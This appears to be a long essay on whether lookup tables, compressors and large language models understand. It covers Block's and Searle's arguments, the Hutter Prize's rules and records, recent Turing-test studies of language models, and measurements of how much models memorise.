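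The proof fails if the room only has to converse as well as a person does. A judge who types 40 words a minute for an hour can't enter a number with more than about 12,000 digits, so the number of possible questions is enormous but finite. People also don't answer all of these questions. Most people asked to multiply two fifty-digit numbers would say they couldn't, so a judge could identify a machine that gave the correct answer at once.

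A rulebook could therefore store the arithmetic that people do in their heads and give excuses for the rest. A table of all products of two numbers of up to three digits has a million entries of 20 bits each, or only 2.5 megabytes. The excuses need a rule, such as "if either number has more than three digits, say that you would need a calculator". This rule covers infinitely many questions, so the rulebook now contains an algorithm, but that algorithm hardly shows any knowledge of arithmetic.

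The judge can make the test harder for this rulebook by allowing pencil and paper. Most adults could add the twenty ten-digit numbers on Levesque's sheet in about ten minutes, and a table for that task needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. If the room has to match a willing and careful person, Choi's conclusion holds after all, but because storage is limited, not because arithmetic is infinite. Gauvrit and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude from the table's exponential growth that the mind is algorithmic.

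A proof that no finite table could pass would have shown Block's machine to be a contradiction, but showing that the table must be enormous does not. Choi concedes that for conversations of limited length Block's challenge "appears to survive", and he relies instead on the table's tiny density and impossible size. Block has an answer to the point about size, since he needs only a logically possible machine.

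### Measuring the length of a program

Block argued that anyone who adds a limit on resources to a definition of intelligence has given up behaviourism. Dowe and Hajek seem to accept this. Choi presents his measure as completing Turing's approach and suggests that a judge could apply it without looking inside the system. The judge would pick a case too large for a stored answer to be plausible and check whether the system still works step by step. This would expose many lookup tables, but not one that covers every case the judge has time to try.

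It is also unclear which length to measure. Choi counts an adder's gates, so doubling the adder's width doubles the length of its description. But an engineer could describe a 64-bit adder as one block of five gates repeated 64 times, and widening it would barely lengthen that description. By that measure, adders do know addition. The same problem arises with a table generated by a program, because the table's shortest description is hardly longer than the program. We therefore can't use the shortest description to distinguish Aunt Bertha's table from the model that produced it.

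Choi has to count what each machine actually stores to get the verdict he wants. This means looking inside the machine, and the count can mislead. McDermott thinks that his fully unrolled table might still be a mind, and a size limit would reject it without showing that he is wrong. In reply to Penrose, Aaronson asks why anyone who eventually has to look inside the computer should bother with computability theory at all. One could ask a similar question about program size. If we may open the machine, we could look directly for a record of the conversation, or for concepts it uses in many different replies.

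Description length also depends on the language used. A programming language could have one short instruction that means "reply as Aunt Bertha would". Her program would then be a few bits long, because all the information about her would be in the language. Wilkenfeld says the choice of language hardly matters if the language is expressive and there is a great deal of data. This is true of growth rates, since a translator between two languages has a fixed length, but when two particular machines are compared, the translator may be longer than either program. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, similarly proves that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which scores a system's performance over many environments, gives a biased score unless one restricts the choice of the universal Turing machine on which it is based.

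Choi accepts that description length depends on the level of detail. Storing a neural network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its density. Describing a brain by its synapses takes about 10¹⁴ bits, and describing a body atom by atom takes about 10³¹, so a person's density could vary by a factor of 10¹⁷. He compares this with physics, where a nucleus is a collection of quarks at one level and of protons and neutrons at another, and nobody considers this a flaw in physics. This is a fair defence of his distinction between memorising and knowing, which depends only on growth. But to rank a brain against a computer by density, we would first have to agree on how to describe each of them.

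### Short programs that take too long

A short program may be useless because it is slow. A program that settles mathematical conjectures by trying every possible text has a short, fixed description and could settle an unlimited number of them. By Choi's criterion it would know an enormous amount of mathematics, although it would take longer than a human lifetime to prove anything interesting.

Choi recognises a trade-off between shortness and speed. Storing ready-made results makes a system quicker but lowers its density, so his man who can only add single digits has a higher density than a child who knows her multiplication table. He regards the amount a system stores as a practical choice that depends on how fast it has to answer. Legg and Hutter likewise leave computational efficiency out of their definition, though their measure rewards an agent for learning quickly from past data. In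 *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) include time in two of the four tests they define. They list the "compression-enhanced" Turing tests of the 1990s among the forerunners of their work.

Another remedy, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is to add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Searching blindly for a proof of *L* bits takes about 2ᴸ steps, which adds *L* bits, as many as writing the proof into the program would. Blind search therefore no longer looks like knowledge. But a program that runs a million times slower than another gets only 20 extra bits, too few to satisfy Dennett, who denied that a slow machine made of beer cans and string would have a mind.

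### Whether generalising gives the symbols meaning

Searle can accept nearly all of this. A short program that covers endless new cases would be easier for the man to memorise than a long one, but he would still not know which symbol stands for a hamburger.

Choi disputes the premise that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, is not sufficient for meaning. He proposes that meaning within a given subject consists in choosing the right operations and applying them in the right order to get correct answers. "The cat sat on the coffee" uses a wrong word, and "The mat sat on the cat" puts the words in the wrong order. On his account, knowing how to multiply is just correctly splitting numbers into digits, adding, carrying and combining the results. He argues that the right arrangement is enough for meaning wherever somebody can specify what counts as a correct answer.

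Choi's argument works only if we accept his account of meaning, and Searle's objection is that correct answers don't amount to meaning. Choi acknowledges this, describing his view as a competing framework and not a refutation of Searle on Searle's own terms. He also excludes subjects in which correctness depends on conscious experience.

Choi also argues that a speaker's contact with the world leaves no trace in a text. Someone who has seen a dog bark and someone who has only read about dogs can write the same sentence, so he concludes that whatever meaning we get from it must be in the words. Searle would agree that the two sentences are identical, and would add that this is why nobody can learn from the room's answers alone whether it understands them. Choi himself locates the difference in the producer of the text, as Searle does.

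Choi also reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to construct a general method or adapt it to a new subject, which his measure doesn't cover. The man who adds single digits knows multiplication whether he worked out the method himself or was taught it. Choi says that somebody had to understand Chinese to write Searle's rulebook, and that the finished book then answers questions its author never considered.

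## The Hutter Prize and compression as a measure of intelligence

Dowe and Hajek wanted a machine to hold a conversation and also to have compressed its knowledge. The Hutter Prize tests only compression. Contestants shrink a fixed extract from Wikipedia as far as they can, and each new record earns money. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who with Shane Legg defined intelligence as performance over many environments, has funded the contest since it began in 2006. The case for it is that compressing text is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, and that predicting text well takes intelligence, though the second claim is open to dispute.

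### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Suppose a program reads a text letter by letter and, before each one, assigns a probability to every letter that could come next. Arithmetic coding can then store the text using log₂(1/*p*) bits per letter, where *p* is the probability the program gave to the letter that actually came next. A letter given a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, one given 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one given 0.02 takes 5.6 bits.

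In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the computer scientist Mahoney contrasts "roses are red" with "roses are rod". Suppose a compression program has read "roses are" and then gives *r* a probability of 0.5, *e* 0.9 and *d* 0.9. The word "red" takes 1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.3 bits, compared with 24 in plain text. If the word were "rod", with probabilities of 0.02 for *o* and 0.5 for *d*, it would take 7.6 bits.

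Arithmetic coding gets these fractions of a bit by encoding the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The letter *r* takes the stretch from 0 to 0.5. Then *e* takes the first nine tenths of that stretch, from 0 to 0.45, and *d* takes the first nine tenths of *e*'s stretch, from 0 to 0.405. The compressor stores a number inside the final stretch, which takes fewer digits when the stretch is wide. The decompressor runs the same predictor, finds the letter whose stretch contains the number, writes that letter, and uses it to predict the next one. Rounding adds about one bit to the entire file.

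A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If its output is 6.3 bits longer when a text ends in "rod" than when it ends in "red", we can treat it as giving "red" about 79 times the probability of "rod", since 2⁶·³ is about 79.

Overconfident predictions make a compressed file longer. Suppose one of two letters must come next, and a program can pick the right one nine times in ten. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.9, it uses 0.47 bits on average. If it gives 0.99, each miss takes 6.6 bits and the average rises to 0.68. Accurate probabilities give the shortest file, so file size measures both how well a program predicts and how accurate its confidence is.

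### Mahoney's argument from prediction to the Turing test

Mahoney argues that an ideal predictor of text would pass the Turing test. Let P(*s*) be the probability that people would produce the string *s*, which may be a whole dialogue. For a question *q* and an answer *a*,

P(*a* given *q*) = P(*qa*) / P(*q*)

If the string "What colour is the sky?" has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the same string followed by "Blue" has a probability of 6 × 10⁻²¹, then a person asked the question says "Blue" 60% of the time. A machine that can compute the probability of every string can give each answer as often as a person would, so the judge cannot tell the two apart.

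The argument first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P. Mahoney says that dropping this assumption helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will forgive some differences. In an earlier paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) claimed that ideal compression is harder than passing the Turing test, because a machine could fool the judge by always giving the most likely answer, whereas a perfect compressor needs the right probability for every answer.

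One objection to compression as a measure of intelligence is that people understand text very well but compress it very badly. Mahoney answers that people are good at the hard part, which is telling likely strings from unlikely ones. They compress badly because the decompressor has to reproduce every probability exactly, and people, unlike computers, can't repeat their judgements that precisely.

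The argument is about a machine that has P exactly, but real programs only approximate it. The compressed size reflects a program's average performance over the whole file, so a program can do well on average and badly on the questions a judge would choose. Suppose that a program can use a fact to save ten bits at the one place where the text mentions it. For a one-gigabyte file, a program would need nearly 900,000 more such facts to improve on the current record by the 1% that the prize requires.

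Mahoney's argument also doesn't depend on how the machine gets P, the probability distribution over replies. Block's lookup table would meet the argument's requirement perfectly if it listed a probability beside each reply. Mahoney's equivalence therefore concerns only the replies, and doesn't help resolve his dispute with Searle.

The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* argues that a program that restores missing text as well as a person has the same understanding. As an example, it removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about characters in web documents and asks the reader to fill the gaps. Someone with no English can copy in a nearby word. Someone who knows English can work out that one gap, before a list of two things, must be "two". An expert in the subject can fill nearly all of them. It also argues that a large enough text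 shows what words mean through their relations to other words, and cites the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence that knowledge one can demonstrate in text can also be learned from text. Searle would answer that the man in his room could run the restoring program by hand and put back "two" without knowing that it was a number.

### Hutter's argument from induction to an ideal agent

Hutter's argument starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction. To predict how a sequence continues, we consider every program that would output what we have seen so far, and give each one a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits. Then we predict by weighted vote. Suppose the sequence is 01 repeated 500 times. One program repeats 01 forever, and another repeats it 500 times and then prints only 1s. If the second program is ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth of the first one's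 weight, so we expect the next digit to be 0.

Hutter added actions and rewards. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers the programs that might be generating its environment, gives shorter ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In Mahoney's simplified summary, the agent guesses that the shortest program consistent with its experience controls the environment. Finding short programs that generate data is compression, which is how compression is linked to intelligence.

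No computer can run AIXI, because no general method finds the shortest program. Hutter also defined a limited version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and *t* steps. It needs on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps, which is more than 10³⁰⁰ for programs of 1,000 bits. In the terms used earlier, the limited agent is computable but not feasible.

The theorem describes what a perfect agent would do, but it doesn't establish that the better of two real compressors is more intelligent. The organisers are more cautious, calling compression "closely related" to intelligence. They also say that a formal definition of intelligence needs a second ingredient, the pursuit of goals, which the contest leaves out.

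### The contest and its limits

The task is to compress *enwik9*, the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from March 2006. About three quarters of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and formatting codes. The contest began with the first 100 million bytes, and in 2020 Hutter raised the size of the file and the prize fund tenfold, to one gigabyte and €500,000. One reason Mahoney gives for choosing a gigabyte is that a person reads, hears, writes and speaks about that much language in a lifetime. Another is that at one bit per character it compresses to 10⁹ bits, the amount of memory Turing thought a machine would need to do well in his test.

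Under the current Hutter Prize rules, a contestant submits a compressor that produces a self-extracting archive. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive, which includes the decompressor. The programs may not use a network, a graphics processor, or any outside file. They may use 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, and must finish within 70,000 hours divided by the machine's score on a standard speed test, which comes to about 49 hours on one of the official machines. An entry that shortens the record by *x*% earns *x*% of the fund, with a minimum of 1%. The public then has 30 days to check the entry, and the contestant must publish the source code.

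The time limit excludes some descriptions that are very short but take too long to run. The organisers remark that if the universe runs on simple laws from a simple starting point, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate all of it and print the part that contains Wikipedia. This would compress *enwik9* extremely well. Levin's penalty for slow programs would do little to exclude it, because the penalty adds only 21 bits to a program that takes 30 days instead of one second.

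### Why a hidden table gains nothing

If only the archive counted, anyone could win by writing a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains *enwik9* and prints it from an empty archive. Counting the decompressor makes the score of that entry one gigabyte. More generally, if a model of the text takes C bits to write down and gives the text a probability of P, the total is

C + log₂(1/P)

A model that contains the whole text assigns it a probability P of 1, so the second term is zero, but C is at least as long as the text's best compression. A model with no information about the text has a tiny C but does not compress it. Moving a passage from the archive into the program shortens the second term and lengthens C by the same number of bits. Wallace used the sum of these two terms to choose between theories.

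Full price is necessary. If the program's bytes counted half, a contestant could move the entire archive into the program and halve the score.

Like the rule for "sang" and "drank", a stored table can still make the archive smaller if the text uses it often enough. The record holder, fx2-cmix, contains such tables. In the run log published in *fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024), 100,088 bytes unpack into a list of 44,515 words. Everything in the archive other than the compressed text takes up only 240,420 bytes, about a fifth of one percent of the total.

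The compressor is 201,043 bytes larger than that. The log shows that it first unpacks a file of exactly 201,043 bytes, which evidently lists the order in which to sort the articles. Orav and Knoll had worked out the order beforehand by using a large commercial language model to turn each article into 1,024 numbers that reflect its subject, then putting similar articles next to each other. The predictor learns as it goes, so a run of articles on related subjects gives it a better chance of guessing the next one. Knowledge from a model much larger than the limits allow entered the contest, but only as this list, which counted towards the score because the rules include the compressor's size.

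### The records

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the contest's main page, lists these results for the one-gigabyte file.

| Date | Author and program | Total bytes | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, phda9 (starting point, no prize) | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov, starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
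| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar, fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav, fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

The last figure is the sum of a 441,463-byte compressor and a 110,351,665-byte archive. The September date marks the start of the comment period, which the organiser James Bowery announced in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*, and the award followed on 8 October. Together with four prizes for the smaller file, the awards add up to €37,895. (The page's headline total, €29,945, leaves out the latest.)

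At the end of April 2026, the prize page still listed Orav and Knoll as the record holders, and the next winner needed a total below 109,685,197 bytes. At least two newer programs build on theirs, Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex and a modified version of it called *cmix-obias*. Its documentation describes cmix-obias as a submission and mentions no award. The program includes 23,002 bytes of numbers learned in advance, another small table that must save more bytes than it adds. A proposal on the contest's forum, *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries, so the record may not last.

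These figures show that programs are improving, but we can't tell from them how close any program is to a person. Mahoney points out that nobody has measured how well people predict *enwik9*. Claude Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, put the information in English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 0.6, *enwik9* would shrink to 75 megabytes, but the comparison is unreliable because Shannon's text had only 26 letters and a space, whereas a quarter of *enwik9* is formatting and other material that is often much easier to predict.

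### Programs outside the limits

Mahoney keeps a separate ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same file but sets no limits on hardware or time. It counts the archive and the decompressor but not the compressor, so fx2-cmix has a slightly lower total there. The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Program | Total bytes | Hours to compress | Memory |
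|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 67 | 7.6 GB |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 173 | 31 GB |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | 76 | 8.8 GB |
| gzip | 322,630,796 | 0.03 | 1.6 MB |

Even if we count their programs twice to allow for the compressor, nncp and cmix are below the prize's threshold. They don't qualify, because nncp needs a graphics processor and cmix needs three times the permitted memory.

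Both are less than 3% smaller than fx2-cmix. Gzip, a standard tool that mainly replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, compresses the file to a third of its size in under two minutes. Shrinking gzip's output by another two thirds takes days of computing. If file size measures intelligence, it is hard to say how much intelligence a 3% difference represents.

### Whether exact restoration rewards trivia

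A Hutter Prize entry must reproduce its text exactly, whereas people who read an article remember its ideas and forget its wording. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone* (2023) argued that this requirement practically forbids comprehension, since it makes every bit equally important. Another reader replied that an efficient program could still store the idea and use a few more bits to record the choice of words.

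Mahoney estimates that if there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence, choosing one of them takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. He considers this small, but at the record holder's rate a sentence of 100 characters takes only 89 bits in total, so the choice of wording could account for about a ninth of them. By comparison, all the progress since 2019 amounts to 5% of the file.

The organisers reply that the wording and the errors are the same for everybody, so they don't favour any contestant. They add that one can't always tell noise from information. Typing *y* for *z* is a common slip on some countries' keyboards, and a program that detected which articles contain it would have learned something about who wrote them. A contest that allowed changes to the text would also need human judges to decide which changes matter. The need for judges is a strong practical reason to require exact restoration.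 The argument that the text is the same for everybody is weaker than it looks, because a contestant can gain as much by predicting the wording better as by predicting the ideas better.

Fraser's lecture slides *The Hutter Prize* (2026) say that nobody knows whether the winning programs are learning grammar, meaning or just formatting. Fraser suspects that a deep model of meaning takes up more bits than it saves. Orav and Knoll's list of changes gives this some support. Their program reduces words to their stems, distinguishes articles and conjunctions from other words, and skips over link and template codes, all of which help to predict text without representing what it is about. The sorting of Wikipedia articles does depend on their subjects, but an outside model did that part.

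In an older experiment, Mahoney took a Thomas Hardy novel and swapped pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The swaps are reversible, so they don't change the amount of information, but each damages a different kind of regularity. The better a compressor did on the original, the more its output grew on the damaged versions. Better compressors were therefore making more use of spelling, grammar and, to some extent, meaning. The seven programs he tried date from the 1990s, and the best needed about 1.9 bits per character, so the experiment doesn't show where the latest gains come from.

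Contestants may also tune their programs to *enwik9*, and the rules allow a program that fails on every other file. Fraser thinks recent entries are probably heavily fitted to *enwik9*. The organisers expect the big gains to come from programs that learn rules from the text and would therefore work on other texts too.

### Whether one gigabyte is enough for a learned model

Large neural networks predict text far better than the hand-built methods of the 1990s, but they store what they have learned in millions or billions of numbers. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, on Gwern Branwen's website, calculates that if those numbers count toward the compressed size, a model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text makes up for its size only after 800 terabytes of text. *Enwik9* is 800,000 times smaller than that. Any model with more than about 110 megabytes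 of learned numbers would fail to beat the present record even if it predicted every letter with certainty.

The organisers' answer is to leave the learned numbers out. An untrained network is a short program. It can start from scratch, predict each piece of text in turn, and adjust itself after each prediction to fit the actual text. The decompressor repeats the same adjustments in the same order, so it arrives at the same numbers without their being stored. The programmer Fabrice Bellard built nncp this way. The larger network in his *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* has 151 million parameters, which would take up more space than the record archive even at one byte each, but the whole nncp program takes up 629 kilobytes.

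This keeps the comparison fair, but the network has to do all its learning during the test. nncp needs 1.19 bits per byte on the first 100 million bytes and 0.85 over the whole gigabyte, because it predicts better once it has read more. Decompressing takes almost as long as compressing, because the network has to learn again. The organisers concede that networks of this kind are still too slow to finish on one ordinary processor in about two days. Either the size limit or the time limit alone would leave room for a large learned model, but the two together do not.

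The organisers also do not let contestants use a standard database of background knowledge, because they believe Wikipedia contains enough knowledge for a program to build its own. If a program could not do this, they say, the file would be too small a sample of human knowledge and the contest should use a larger one.

### Whether progress came from somewhere else

Branwen's essay argues more broadly that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, though it grants that the rule on size is an elegant defence against memorising. Progress came from larger models, more text and faster hardware, all of which the rules exclude. The essay compares the winners to programmers who produce impressive graphics from tiny files.

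The organisers set the limits to reward ideas that anyone could have, rather than the largest budget. One of their most successful contestants had no computer with enough memory and used to cycle seven or eight kilometres to test his program on somebody else's. Bowery and others also give a scientific reason, citing Sara Hooker's argument in her paper "The Hardware Lottery" that researchers favour ideas that suit the hardware they happen to have and may dismiss good ideas that don't. A contest on ordinary processors gives those ideas a chance. The organisers say they would be thrilled if a winning method excelled at other tasks when given a thousand times the resources.

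So far no winning method has done so. The principle behind the contest has been more successful than the contest itself. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, notes that the contest's winners were predicting the next piece of text years before this became the standard way to build language models. Developers train language models to reduce the same quantity, log₂(1/*p*) per piece of text, and usually report it in another form, perplexity. Unlike Hutter, they measure it on separate test text and don't count the size of the model. Hutter objects that nobody can be sure the test text hasn't leaked into the training text.

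Branwen's essay proposes a different safeguard, testing models on text that doesn't exist yet. Contestants would submit programs, and the organisers would score them on edits made to Wikipedia over the following months. Each program would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. Program size would no longer need to count, because nobody can store future edits in advance. However, the score would no longer be a fixed number that anyone could recompute from the same file twenty years later.

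### One fixed text and conversations nobody has had

The *enwik9* file is its own lookup table and fits on a cheap memory card. It would correspond to a single long branch of Block's tree. A table for the Turing test has to cover every branch, including conversations that no one will ever have, and by McDermott's assumptions there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ branches. A short description of *enwik9* doesn't give us a short description of the whole tree.

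A good score is still some evidence of how well a program would handle other text. Orav and Knoll's decompressor takes up 240 kilobytes and saves nearly 890 megabytes, so hardly any of the saving can come from stored passages. Most of it must come from regularities that the program found in the articles it had already restored and that also held in the next one. The program can therefore handle new text, an ability Block's machine lacks. This ability may be narrow, because the new text always comes from the same encyclopedia.

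The program also relies on the archive to supply the right letter whenever it predicts badly, and it continues from there. These corrections make up almost all of the 110 megabytes. A program answering a judge would have no such archive, because the conversation hasn't happened yet. It would have to choose each letter itself and build the rest of its reply on that choice.

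## Whether large language models are compressed lookup tables

A language model writes its replies without such an archive, choosing one word fragment, or *token*, at a time. Searle and Block had to imagine their machines, but researchers can now question a language model, measure its size and look inside it to test whether it is a compressed lookup table.

### The sizes of the table and the model

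Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads 1,000 of them, about 750 words, before choosing the next one. A table that did the same job would need a row for every possible text of 1,000 tokens, which is 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, rows. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but at Shieber's figure of 5 bits per word, about 10¹¹²⁹ would still read like ordinary English. By comparison, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.1 × 10¹² bits, or 140 gigabytes.

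A lookup table the size of the model would be nearly useless. Each row has to store one of 50,000 tokens, which takes 16 bits, so 140 gigabytes can hold 70 billion rows. That is enough for all 2.5 billion two-token contexts, but for only about one in 1,800 three-token contexts.

A large language model is clearly not Block's table. Whether it is a compressed table depends on which table we mean. It is a short description of the table of its own replies, but so is every other program.

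The claim that a large language model is a compressed lookup table is more informative if it refers to the model's training text. It then means that the model mostly stores and reproduces what people have written, and researchers can measure how far that is true.

### Turing tests of language models

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges exchange messages with a person and a program side by side and then identify the person. Judges who can't tell them apart pick the program half the time. In the first two studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants alternated between judging and being questioned. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters.

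Some programs received only a short prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. An earlier version of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gives the persona prompt, which includes an instruction to keep most replies under five words. The judges also talked with ELIZA for comparison. In a third study, 205 online participants played games that each lasted a full 15 minutes. This study used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

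Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit and got the opposite result. Their judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after 14 minutes on average. They also ran the game Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges were right in only 16 of 37 of those games, after 24 minutes on average. Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as in the man's game, and GPT-4-Turbo failed that test badly.

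Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and prompted it to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of the slang-using persona. In their games, length did not predict whether the judge was right. The model and prompt may therefore explain the failure just as well as the extra time does.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit. They ran their test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for a model because less Finnish text is available for training. They asked the model, GPT-5.2, to write its own prompt. Of 36 judges, 17 were right at the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true rate of correct answers could be nearly two in three. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a person.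 In the 23 exchanges where they gave this reason, they were right twice and wrong 15 times.

| Study | Program | Length of test | Games | Judges who took the program for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
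| | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | GPT-5.2, in Finnish | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | 44% |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human, without changing the model's parameters. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew. He thinks the Turing test increasingly measures how humanlike a program seems.

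People may also miss real differences. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 judgements on language and vision tasks. Human judges did worse than simple classifiers, though the classifiers had usually been trained on labelled examples and the people had not. When judges could question a person and a model live, they always identified GPT-3.5-Turbo but sometimes missed a LLaMa model with 70 billion parameters, the size in the comparison above. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models judged one another in group discussions, and the models sometimes passed for people.

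### What the tests say about exponential resources

The results for LLaMa-3.1-405B fit badly with Aaronson's speculation that passing the Turing test takes exponential resources. The model's 405 billion parameters take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's method, a table of that size could cover conversations in which the judge types eight words.

In the five-minute games, a judge and each witness typically exchanged eight messages, about four of them from the judge. If each message had ten words, a lookup table would need about 10⁶⁰ rows. In the 15-minute games the judge sent about eleven messages, and the table would need more than 10¹⁶⁵ rows. The same LLaMa model played both versions with no added parameters. Among online participants, judges took it for the human in 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the longer ones, a drop that could be due to chance.

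Testing at only two lengths can't rule out slow exponential growth, such as Aaronson's example of 1.00000001ⁿ. But the speculation can hold only if the growth is too slow to show up in fifteen minutes, and growth that slow is no obstacle in the tests people actually run.

The five-minute results are less useful against Block. A table built to the limits of physics could cover a judge who types 60 to 90 words, which is more than a judge types in a typical five-minute game. The argument that a model is not a table therefore has to rest on the model's known size, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

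A test's duration is also a poor guide to how much conversation it includes. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of one or several hours, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, and rewards for judging correctly. Until somebody runs such tests with current models, we don't know whether a judge who typed a thousand words would still be fooled.

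The judges also mostly kept to familiar topics, unlike the random questioner in Shieber's calculation. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried to override the program's instructions. A high pass rate in small talk is weak evidence of how a program would do in those other kinds of conversation.

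French expected questions about bodily experience to expose a machine, but Jones and Bergen found them among the least effective, probably because people have written so much about such experiences. Their effectiveness seems to depend on the subject. Segersven and Henttonen describe a test among rock climbers in which the model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

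### The model as a lossy record of text

Lossy compression, which most digital photographs use, permanently discards detail. Lossless compression is a useful starting point for understanding why lossy compression might describe a language model.

Any model that predicts text can compress it, as in the Hutter Prize. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures models by how well they compress text and finds that larger ones compress it further but need more computation. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) assumes that the receiver already has a small model. This model drafts an answer and improves it by asking a stronger model yes-or-no questions, so each reply takes one bit to send. For lossless compression of text that models wrote, adding a small set of parameters for each subject doubled the saving. These results do not count the size of the model that the receiver already has.

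If the compressed size includes the model's parameters, a 140-gigabyte model would "compress" the Hutter Prize file to more than 140 times its original size.

The same model adds much less overhead when we spread its size over the text it learned from. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 terabytes of plain text at about four characters a token. (The paper's figure of 7 terabytes on disk is closer to the text's size at Shannon's one bit per character.) Spread over 60 terabytes, even the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model add only 0.02 bits to each byte of text.

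To restore the text exactly, though, we would also need corrections for every token that the model predicted imperfectly. At 0.8 bits per byte, a little better than the Hutter Prize record, the corrections would take 6 terabytes, so the model would be only about 2% of the whole archive. Users get the model without the corrections, and it can produce text like the original but can restore little of it word for word.

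Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of small language models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can shorten their description only by storing information about them. The models stored small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however many strings the model saw. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

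Other methods give lower figures. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) kept a trained language model's weights fixed and stored random sequences in added parameters. One such model needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence containing 704 bits of information, because it had been trained to predict language. Training the added parameters reduced this to about 840 bits even for random sequences outside the training data, because the parameters learned what random text looks like. The study therefore counted a sequence as partly stored only when the model needed fewer than 704 bits to encode it.

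| Source | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, from scratch | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, as cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) | Invented facts | about 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in add-on parameters | at least 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | 0.8 |

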